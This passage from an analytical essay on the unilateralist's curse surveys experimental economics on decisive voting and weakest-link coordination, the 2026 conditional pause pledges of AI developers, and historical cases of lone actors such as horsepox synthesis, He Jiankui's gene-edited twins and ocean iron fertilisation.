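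Later experiments support a weaker version of the theory. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, participants considered when their votes would matter, but generally less than the theory predicts. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) left out the explicit probabilities that participants in such experiments usually receive. Participants still voted differently under unanimity and majority rules, so this kind of reasoning doesn't seem to require exact probabilities.

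The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson thought it was missing good investments, so it let any member of its committee approve an investment alone. Members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke cite this case in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* and report ten experiments on the same question. In one, 140 MBA students in teams of three to five voted on nine start-ups. Teams gained two points for each successful investment and lost one for each failure. Students voted for an average of 3.89 start-ups when approval required two votes, and 2.86 when it required one.

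The students were more cautious when they could commit the team alone, but probably not by enough to offset the looser rule. If five members voted independently at these average rates, the team would invest in 72 per cent of the start-ups when it needed two votes and 85 per cent when it needed one. If the students had voted yes as often under the one-vote rule as under the two-vote rule, the team would have invested in 94 per cent. The real votes were probably not independent, because some start-ups looked better than others to everyone, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

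Other experiments in the series suggest that people do not always consider that their vote might be decisive unless prompted. Under a one-vote rule, Piezunka and Schilke asked some participants to write about a situation in which the team had invested only because of their vote, and what this implied about the start-up. Those participants then voted for 3.45 start-ups on average, compared with 3.84 among participants who had written about an unrelated subject. In an experiment with teams of three and six, Piezunka and Schilke found no clear evidence that people in the larger teams were more careful. They suggest that the difference in size may have been too small for participants to notice.

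*Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) compared games in which one player's choice can reveal private information to another with games in which neither player has any information to reveal. Behaviour differed sharply between the two. More participants took account of what a choice revealed when they knew how the other player would behave. Participants also responded more strongly to bad news revealed by a choice than to good news. This is mildly encouraging, since a unilateralist who turns out to be decisive has learned something bad about the initiative.

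### Cursed reasoning and experience

The evidence from auctions is less favourable. In laboratory auctions the winner's curse persists even when stakes are high, when the experimenter gives all the bidders extra information and when they have moderate experience. It fades only among extremely experienced bidders. *Cursed Rationalizability* describes a 1989 experiment by Douglas Dyer and colleagues in which managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts in their ordinary work, did no better than students. The managers had probably learned rules of thumb that worked in the construction business but not in the laboratory.

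Oil companies seem to do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reports that Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) found firms behaving very rationally in federal auctions of oil leases. But these firms bid repeatedly for similar leases, and Dyer and colleagues expected the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets and in those where participants come and go. Irreversible steps resemble those markets more than oil lease auctions, because few actors take more than one such step and many of the technologies involved are new.

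In 2005, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an influential account of the mistake, called *cursed equilibrium*. Cursed players know how often others act and how likely the initiative is to be good, but they treat other people's restraint as if it were unrelated to whether the initiative is good. The degree of error ranges from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a fully cursed one.

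In the example of the 15 scientists, even a partial error makes publishing a bad paper more likely. When the degree of error is 0, they play the randomised equilibrium and the group publishes a bad paper 42.6 per cent of the time. At 0.5, each scientist with a good signal publishes about 27 per cent of the time, and the group publishes a bad paper about 65 per cent of the time. From about two-thirds upwards, they all follow their own signals, and the group publishes a bad paper 98.7 per cent of the time. People who understand most of the argument but underrate what others' silence means could therefore do nearly as badly as those who ignore it.

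Eyster and Rabin's theory assumes that players know how others usually behave, but players with enough experience to know this should also have noticed that they keep losing money. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li drop this assumption and require only that players expect others to choose sensibly, given how those others reason.

One of their examples shows that a player can predict everyone else's behaviour correctly and still make the mistake. Conditions are good with probability 3/4. One player knows whether they are good and takes part only if they are. The other must decide whether to enter without knowing. Entering earns 1 if the informed player takes part. If the informed player stays out, entering loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the informed player stays out only in bad conditions, the expected payoff from entering is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5)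 = −0.5, and a rational player stays out.

A cursed player also expects the informed player to take part three times in four, but thinks that conditions would still be good with probability 3/4 if the informed player stayed out. On that view, entering alone loses only 2 on average, so entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = +0.25. The cursed player therefore enters, and loses money on average. In a 2025 experiment that Cohen and Li cite, Nagel and colleagues had participants bid against computers that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results count against false beliefs about opponents as the cause of this mistake. It seems more likely that people have trouble reasoning about a situation that has not yet happened.

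### A direct test of the curse

The jury and auction experiments tested the reasoning behind the curse, but the experiments by Lewis and colleagues tested the curse itself. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava describes the game from their fifth experiment and simulates it on a computer. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a prize for the group. Each participant privately receives a clue and the probability that it is correct, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. If any member decides to open box B, the group must open B. Otherwise, it opens A.

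The best rule that all members can follow is to choose B only when a clue pointing to it is reliable enough, and the required reliability rises with group size. Solving the game mathematically gives a threshold of about 74 per cent for a group of three, 92 per cent for 15 and 97 per cent for 50. Baldava's simulation uses a rough fit to the participants' actual choices, with a prize of one cent. The fitted threshold averages about 76 per cent for groups of three and 15, and 77 per cent for 50. These figures, which are not Lewis and colleagues' own, suggest that participants were about as careful as they should have been in the smallest groups and hardly more careful in the largest.

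If 50 people all used a bar of 77 per cent, they would open box B about 93 per cent of the time when the prize was in box A. At the best bar, they would make this mistake about 6 per cent of the time and miss a prize in box B only about 3 per cent of the time. Careful reasoning works much better here than for the 15 scientists because some participants receive almost conclusive clues. In Baldava's fit, raising the prize to a dollar made people demand about four percentage points more confidence, although the prize's size doesn't affect the best bar.

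## Restraint as a good that the weakest link provides

Even if all twenty nations correctly agreed that the aerosol programme harms the world, one might still go ahead for private gain, or because it expected a neighbour to go first and wanted to be the one choosing the dose. Economists use the theory of public goods to explain failures like this among people who agree on the facts.

### How contributions combine

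A *public good* is a benefit, such as clean air, that one person can enjoy without using it up or keeping others from it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules. Under the *best-shot* rule the amount available equals the largest single contribution, and under the *weakest-link* rule it equals the smallest. His example of a *weakest-link public good* was a low, round island where each family builds the dike along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

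Economists such as Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied these distinctions to relations between states. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett points out that countries' cuts in greenhouse gases add up, whereas one well-equipped country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if the virus had kept circulating there, the rest of the world would have had to continue vaccinating.

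The rule affects how tempting it is to *free ride*, or enjoy the good while others provide it. When contributions add up, a country can do less and let others make up part of the difference. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can do that, so a country that does less lowers the level for itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under each rule. As theory predicts, people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

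Restraint from an irreversible step is a weakest-link good, because a single breach defeats everyone else's restraint. If each of 100 actors is 99 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each actor to be about 99.9 per cent reliable.

Effort is best spent on the least reliable actor. If 99 actors are each 99 per cent reliable and the last is only 50 per cent reliable, restraint holds about 18.5 per cent of the time. Bringing the last actor up to 99 per cent raises that to about 37 per cent, while making one of the others perfectly reliable raises it only to 18.7 per cent.

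Some kinds of restraint don't fit the weakest-link rule well, and Barrett puts mutual restraint in its own category. One more atmospheric nuclear test adds fallout but doesn't cancel the benefit of other countries' restraint. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers such intermediate cases, including "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still count. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen is close to a pure weakest-link case, since a single publication does nearly all the harm.

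### Defection without disagreement

The formula for restraint is the same as for the curse, with p as each actor's chance of defecting. But better evidence lowers p when the danger is an honest mistake, and can raise it when actors defect for gain. An accurate study showing that the aerosols would help one nation's farmers at everyone else's expense gives that nation a new reason to act. If no other nation has acted, that should worry a well-meaning nation, but a self-interested one would conclude only that it has no competitors.

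An actor may also defect out of fear. Suppose each nation's payoff depends on its own choice and on whether the others all hold back:

| | All the others hold | At least one other acts |
|---|---|---|
| This nation holds | 10 | 0 |
| This nation acts | 6 | 4 |

Holding is better if everyone else holds, and otherwise acting is better. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If the 6 were a 12, acting would be better whatever the others did, and the game would be a *prisoner's dilemma*.

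Let q be the chance that all the others hold. Holding is worth 10q on average, and acting is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so a nation should hold only if q is above one half. With one other nation, that nation must be more than 50 per cent likely to hold. With 99 others, each must be at least 99.3 per cent reliable. If a nation thinks each is only 99 per cent reliable, it should act, because it would put the chance that they all hold at 37 per cent. Restraint could therefore collapse among a hundred nations that all want it to be universal and nearly always keep their word, because each doubts the others slightly too much.

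The formal definition in *What counts as defection?* applies to only some of these choices. When all the others are certain to hold, acting leaves the actor 4 worse off, so it isn't defection in that sense. With two nations and the payoffs above, acting benefits the actor and harms the pair when the chance that the other nation holds is between 12.5 and 50 per cent. Below 12.5 per cent, restraint is so unlikely to succeed that acting is better for the pair as well.

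One defection can set off others if actors differ in how many breaches they will tolerate before acting themselves. Suppose one of the twenty nations will act whatever happens, another will act after seeing one breach, another after two, and so on. All twenty will act in turn. But if the nation that would have acted after one breach waits for two, only the first nation acts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this reasoning in 1978 to explain why, of two almost identical crowds, one can riot while the other watches a single person break a window. A chain reaction matters less when the first breach does all the harm than when breaches are partial, such as small trial releases, and continued restraint can still prevent most of the harm.

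### The minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested whether people can sustain a weakest-link good when nobody gains from its failure. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking, in each of ten rounds. Each round, a person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned $0.10.

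In the first round about 31 per cent of people chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number chosen in each of the seven groups was 1, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of people were choosing it. Nearly everyone chose 7 when the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, but the groups fell back to 1 when they restored it.

Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is above one half. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must therefore be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7. In a pair, the partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7. Nearly all pairs that stayed together for the whole session reached 7. Results were mixed when partners changed every round, so familiarity mattered as well as group size.

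Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the results to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. He finds that the results fit predictions based on evolutionary stability, the biologist John Maynard Smith's term for behaviour that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Choosing 1 is stable in this sense because a single person who tries 7 loses money.

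Even in pairs, how much people stand to lose by misplacing their trust affects what they do. Goeree and Holt (2005) randomly matched people who each chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for their own. Any effort that both players chose was an equilibrium at either of the two costs tested. But average effort ended up near 160 when each unit cost 25 cents and near 125 when it cost 75 cents. Reducing what an actor loses by holding back while others defect may therefore support restraint, even if the actor would gain just as much from defecting.

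Large groups can do better if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber began with pairs and slowly added members, up to twelve, letting newcomers see how the group had played. Some of these groups kept choosing high numbers, which groups that began with twelve people failed to do. An agreement on restraint might likewise begin with a few trusted members and admit others as its record grows. But starting small gives no protection against outsiders who can already take the step.

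Communication often helps too. When people can announce an intended number before each round, even groups of nine can quickly reach high numbers, although the announcements aren't binding. Some economists conclude from such results that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. But everyone in these games wants the others to choose high numbers and has no reason to lie, whereas a nation planning a secret release would promise restraint as readily as an honest one.

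The evidence on leadership is mixed. In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) picked one member of each group at random to urge the rest to choose high numbers. Pairs did well and groups of about ten did badly, mainly because of their size, but participants credited or blamed the leaders. Leaders may do more when they can change the incentives. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models international leadership and the rules that states might accept before they know how those rules will affect them. It finds that, for weaker-link goods, some self-enforcing arrangements improve on what states reach by acting separately.

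Restraint is probably harder in reality than in these experiments, where nobody profits from a low number and each round offers another chance. Real actors also may not know how hard restraint is for the others. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg model a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs, and show that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. A nation that would hold back if it knew that restraint was easy for the others may not do so when it has to guess.

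### The free driver

Free riding usually leaves the world with too little of a public good. The economist Martin Weitzman used the term *free driver* for the opposite problem, in which one actor provides too much. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), he observes that an aerosol programme is cheap enough for one state to carry out alone if it thought itself in danger. Small companies have already tried their own releases.

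Suppose twenty nations with perfect forecasts want different amounts of cooling, from zero to 1.9 degrees in steps of a tenth. Each can add cooling particles to the atmosphere, but none can remove them. The nation that wants 1.9 degrees adds enough particles to reach that level, while the others add none and end up with more cooling than they want. The largest intervention sets the amount of cooling, which is the best-shot rule. Since the nation that intervenes most also shows the least restraint, collective restraint follows the weakest-link rule.

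Weitzman proposes a vote that requires a supermajority, whose size depends on how much worse it is to do too much than too little. Suppose each nation loses 3 for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants and 1 for every degree short of it. The total loss is then lowest if cooling increases only while at least three-quarters of the nations want more. In the example, it would stop at half a degree. The rule identifies the best level for the group, but it does not by itself make the nation that wants 1.9 degrees accept the result.

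Other nations might be able to cancel the intervention, for instance by releasing gases that warm the planet. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) models this possibility. The free driver can no longer set the level of cooling alone, but the result depends on how far apart the countries' preferences are. They may agree on an amount of cooling, sign a treaty that bans both cooling and counteracting it, or escalate against each other and end up worse off.

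Counteraction works only if the threat is credible and the effects can be cancelled. A country that would suffer from its own countermeasure may not carry it out. And although a country can warm a planet that another has cooled, no one can make people forget a published method for building a weapon.

### Paying the weakest link

The simplest remedy economists suggest is to pay the actor most likely to defect. Richer countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones partly because this protected their own citizens. If a release would bring one nation a net gain of 20 and each of the other nineteen a loss of 10, the nineteen can each pay it slightly more than 1 to hold back, and everyone is better off.

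Payments may also help groups that have already failed. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let four-person groups settle into low effort in a weakest-link game, then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, and large increases in the reward worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached a higher level, cutting the reward had little effect. This suggests that a temporary payment can sometimes establish lasting restraint, at least where the problem was mistrust and nobody had a private reason to defect.

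Payments work less well if many actors are tempted. If each of the twenty nations could gain 20 by acting, every payment to one tempted nation would have to come from another. Paying for restraint also gives nations that never intended to act a reason to pretend they did.

Some defectors want something that money can't provide. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after rumours spread that the vaccine would make girls infertile. Vaccination was already free, so a lower price could not have settled the dispute. Kano, the last state to hold out, resumed in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country whose products the state's leaders trusted. By then, polio from northern Nigeria had spread to countries that had been free of it.

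Offering something other than money can sometimes work when cash does not. A government that fears drought may accept guaranteed food imports in exchange for restraint, and a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may delay publication if a journal records who made it first. A sincere unilateralist is harder to satisfy. Someone who believes that releasing a modified mosquito will save a million lives would see money to hold back as a bribe to let people die, but might accept a faster official trial. There is little to offer a group that values the act itself, such as a sect that wants to bring about the end of the world.

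### Smaller groups and conditional pledges

Restraint is more likely to hold when fewer actors can take the step, whatever their motives. If each actor is 99 per cent reliable, restraint holds about 90 per cent of the time with ten actors and 37 per cent with a hundred. But the excluded actors must lose the ability to act. A treaty among ten willing nations out of a hundred leaves the other ninety able to take the step. Exclusion can also create defectors, because some states want a technology for the status or security it brings and resent a rule that reserves it for others.

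In an assurance game, actors can make their restraint conditional on that of others. A nation risks less by promising to hold back only as long as everyone else does than by promising to hold back regardless, so it is more likely to sign a conditional agreement. Some treaties solve the problem of who goes first by taking effect only when enough parties have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, required ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions.

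Conditional pledges have a drawback when only some actors defect. If a hundred actors each promise restraint only while all the others show it, a single breach releases the other ninety-nine, whom unconditional pledges would still bind. The difference hardly matters for a fully irreversible step, because the first breach already does the harm. In either case, conditional pledges need verification, because actors can't respond to a breach they don't know about. They also don't deter an actor who would prefer to defect even if sure that everyone else would show restraint.

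Withdrawal clauses involve a similar trade-off. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The clause probably made joining easier for cautious governments, and the notice period gives others time to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It wanted the weapon itself, and neither the aid it had received nor the notice period stopped it.

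Heitzig (2026) studies this asymmetry in *Does the grand coalition form?*, using a model of countries that link their carbon markets. An agreement must be signed by every country it covers, but in one version of the model a single member can end it. Even then, a global agreement never dissolves once it has formed, because a member that would gain by leaving would not have signed. Reaching a global agreement is harder, because the countries that do best under the existing blocs can refuse the one on offer, even if every country would be glad to join some global agreement.

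Heitzig's model assumes that members can pay each other any amount. Without unlimited transfers, an agreement that has formed still lasts, but much of the argument that one will form fails. The model also keeps each country's interests fixed, which is a strong assumption over decades. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 after a change of president, and left again in January 2026 after another change.

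### The AI developers' pledges of 2026

AI companies faced the choice between unconditional and conditional pledges in 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to follow its stricter recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that the old policy always allowed revision if rivals did not follow. Critics replied that the old policy had read as an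 unconditional promise.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might treat such a pact as an illegal agreement to restrict output. The features that would make the pact credible, such as verification and consequences for defection, would also help prove that it existed. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the antitrust problem.

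In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to this step unilaterally but left limits on the pace of development to joint action. The evaluators matter for a conditional pledge because they could tell each company whether the others were complying.

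Anthropic has since taken further steps alone. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (30 November), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models. No binding limit on the other companies had followed by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

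It is unclear whether verification would be enough to bring about a full pause. Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but also that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would not. If thezvi is right, a guarantee that every rival would stop would remove only one of Amodei's objections.

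## Moratoria and taboos that lone actors tested

The AI developers' pledges are only months old, so they are little evidence of whether restraint lasts. Scientists have a longer record of restraint, sometimes under a written moratorium and sometimes only because everyone in a field considered a step off limits.

### Moratoria that held for a time

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One worry was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, with no way to recall them. Only a few laboratories had the technique, but it was easy to learn. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed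 on conditions for resuming the work.

Some scientists doubted that the danger was real. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but argued at Asilomar for ending the moratorium. Doubters still had little reason to break it, because it lasted only seven months, the scientists it restricted had set its terms, and nobody was yet selling products made with recombinant DNA. Researchers faced more pressure to break the rules that followed. In 1977 a group in San Francisco, racing rivals to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA, so the postponed experiments were probably harmless. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the delay did little harm.

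In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Both scientists thought that knowing the relevant mutations would help health officials spot a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy it. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which they extended to a year.

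The pause held, but the new viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The remaining question was whether to publish the methods, since publication could not be undone. An American advisory board first recommended leaving out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it backed full publication, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers appeared within months.

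Armstrong says that when critics challenged research of this kind, the scientists relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He thinks these tools work for ordinary laboratory risks but were not designed for a small chance of an enormous disaster. The United States later imposed stronger limits, though they bind only laboratories that need federal money. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding research that might make flu and some other viruses more dangerous, and a presidential order of May 2025 again halted federal money for the most dangerous work.

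In December 2024, 38 scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, before anyone was able to make them. Living things build their proteins from left-handed molecules and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Several of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells, which they estimated would take at least another decade.

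Restraint is easy while nobody can make a mirror cell or has invested much in trying. But the call has no legal force, and it is unclear exactly where scientists should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists have already made mirror versions of some enzymes. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, researchers disagreed about how much of this earlier work to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins, would be useful to drug makers but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

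### Rabbits in Australia and a virus in New Zealand

Thomas Austin broke no rule when he imported his rabbits to Australia in 1859. Bostrom and colleagues note that the continent had almost no wild rabbits at the time and that many people could have introduced them. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting and a touch of home. His guess had some basis, since earlier settlers had brought rabbits without starting a plague. In 2022, Joel Alves and colleagues published genetic evidence tracing the invasion mainly to Austin's rabbits, which probably spread because they were partly wild and better suited to the country.

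The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus, which killed most of them, but the survivors were more resistant and the population recovered. A second virus, which causes a fatal bleeding disease in rabbits, escaped from an island test site in 1995, before the government had decided whether to release it.

New Zealand's farmers wanted the second virus too. Their government considered the request and refused it in July 1997. Within weeks somebody had smuggled the virus in, and farmers were spreading it with bait they had mixed in kitchen blenders. The government could no longer get rid of the virus, so it legalized its use. Unlike Austin, the farmers had heard the objections. They also stood to gain from better pasture, while the whole country bore any risk to other wildlife.

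### Two disclosures about nuclear weapons

In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might be used to make a bomb and vowed to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and that Britain needed to know. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he unilaterally triggered the British project by confiding in his colleagues. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, but left before it finished because he had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

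That account probably overstates Rotblat's influence. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, independently calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, and their memorandum persuaded the British government to investigate. Much of the basic physics was also public. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had asked colleagues in several countries to keep their neutron measurements secret. Some in the United States agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published in March and April. Joliot's refusal is a better example of lone defection than Rotblat's disclosure, because others had asked him directly to hold back and one publication was enough to end the secrecy.

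In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the mechanism from unclassified sources and interviews. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to know the secret and that each had chosen to keep it. In fact, five had tested hydrogen bombs by then. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite and fuelled the Cold War. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought the benefits of openness outweighed this risk. Better evidence might have changed their estimate of the risk, but not how much they valued public debate.

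In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive* not to publish an article on hydrogen bomb design by Howard Morland, an amateur researcher. The order bound only the magazine, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November. No public evidence shows that the article helped any country build a bomb, but a government that had used it would be unlikely to admit this.

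### Horsepox by mail order

Smallpox has not circulated since the 1970s, and the known remaining stocks are in two secure laboratories. In 2017 news broke that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA his team had ordered by post. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, puts the reported cost at $100,000. Horsepox is not a danger to people, but it is similar enough to smallpox that the same techniques could help someone recreate smallpox. Nobody had published a synthesis of any virus in this group before.

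*Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024) lists the team's three reasons for the work: to show that such a synthesis was possible, to make a virus that could attack cancer cells, and to develop a smallpox vaccine. Seth Lederman, an executive at the company that paid for the research, told Michigan Public (2018) that he wanted a safer vaccine. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* likewise says that a vaccine based on horsepox might work better than existing ones and have fewer side effects.

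Most biosecurity specialists who commented disagreed. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz finds that the scientific case for the vaccine is weak and the business case is weaker. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) says that the work crossed a red line. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall are less alarmed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluding that such viruses remain technically difficult to make even with the method published, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

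No moratorium covered the work, so the restraint Evans tested was informal. He had described the work to a World Health Organization committee before the news broke. In *Horsepox synthesis*, the physician Gregory Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred goes ahead with research that ought to be left alone.

The case partly fits the curse. The scientists appear to have believed in the benefits, and most outside specialists thought the benefits too small to justify the risk. But the company also hoped to sell a vaccine, so its judgement was not based only on the common good. Publication created a second unilateralist situation. *Science* and *Nature Communications* had turned the paper down, though not necessarily because of the danger, before *PLOS One* published it on 19 January 2018. An author can keep submitting a paper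 until a journal accepts it, so one journal's refusal gives little protection.

The method is now public, and no legal penalty followed. In January 2020 the same company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz observes that almost nobody seemed to notice. That may mean the danger was smaller than critics had feared, or that one breach had made the next seem ordinary. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses horsepox to draw attention to privately funded research. A government that controls such work only through its own grants has little influence over a company that funds its own research.

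### The first gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had genetically edited as embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The editing tool, CRISPR, was widely available, and many fertility clinics working with a competent laboratory could have done the same.

Nearly everyone in the field thought it was far too early when He Jiankui created gene-edited babies. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to create edited children before the safety questions were settled and the public broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also prohibited implanting edited embryos. He Jiankui saw himself as helping families and pointed to a 2017 report by the American national academies that left room for trials under strict conditions.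 His work did not come close to meeting those conditions. Doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people.

Several American scientists knew of the plan. Some urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm. Each may have assumed that someone else would intervene or that a private warning was enough. Restraint in this field depended on the disapproval of colleagues, which deters only people who care about it before they act.

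He Jiankui's edits cannot be removed from the girls' bodies, and the girls could pass them to their children. In March 2019 a group of scientists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. A few months later the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to make edited babies too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, finding that he had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

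The episode set the field back for a time but did not end interest in it. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research into how to edit embryos safely. Since 2015, American law has prevented regulators from reviewing any trial that would produce edited children, so a company would have to go abroad to run one lawfully.

### Iron in the Pacific

In July 2012 a company working with the Haida village of Old Massett spread about a hundred tonnes of iron compounds in the ocean west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off the coast of Canada. Anyone with a fishing boat and enough money could have done the same. The iron fed plankton, which the American businessman Russ George and his partners hoped would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, allowing them to sell carbon credits.

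Parties to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, had agreed in 2008 that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. The Convention on Biological Diversity had adopted a similar restriction. Villagers had voted to fund the project, which supporters described as restoring their fishery. Many marine scientists objected that the project was too poorly designed to show whether it had worked. According to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), the United Nations said the project broke environmental rules.

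The plankton bloom faded within months, so the physical effects were probably temporary. Salmon catches were high in 2013, but without a proper comparison nobody can tell whether the iron contributed. Canadian officials searched the company's offices that year, and the company parted with George. Also in 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a later version of the treaty, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect over the following decade.

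### Sulphur in the stratosphere

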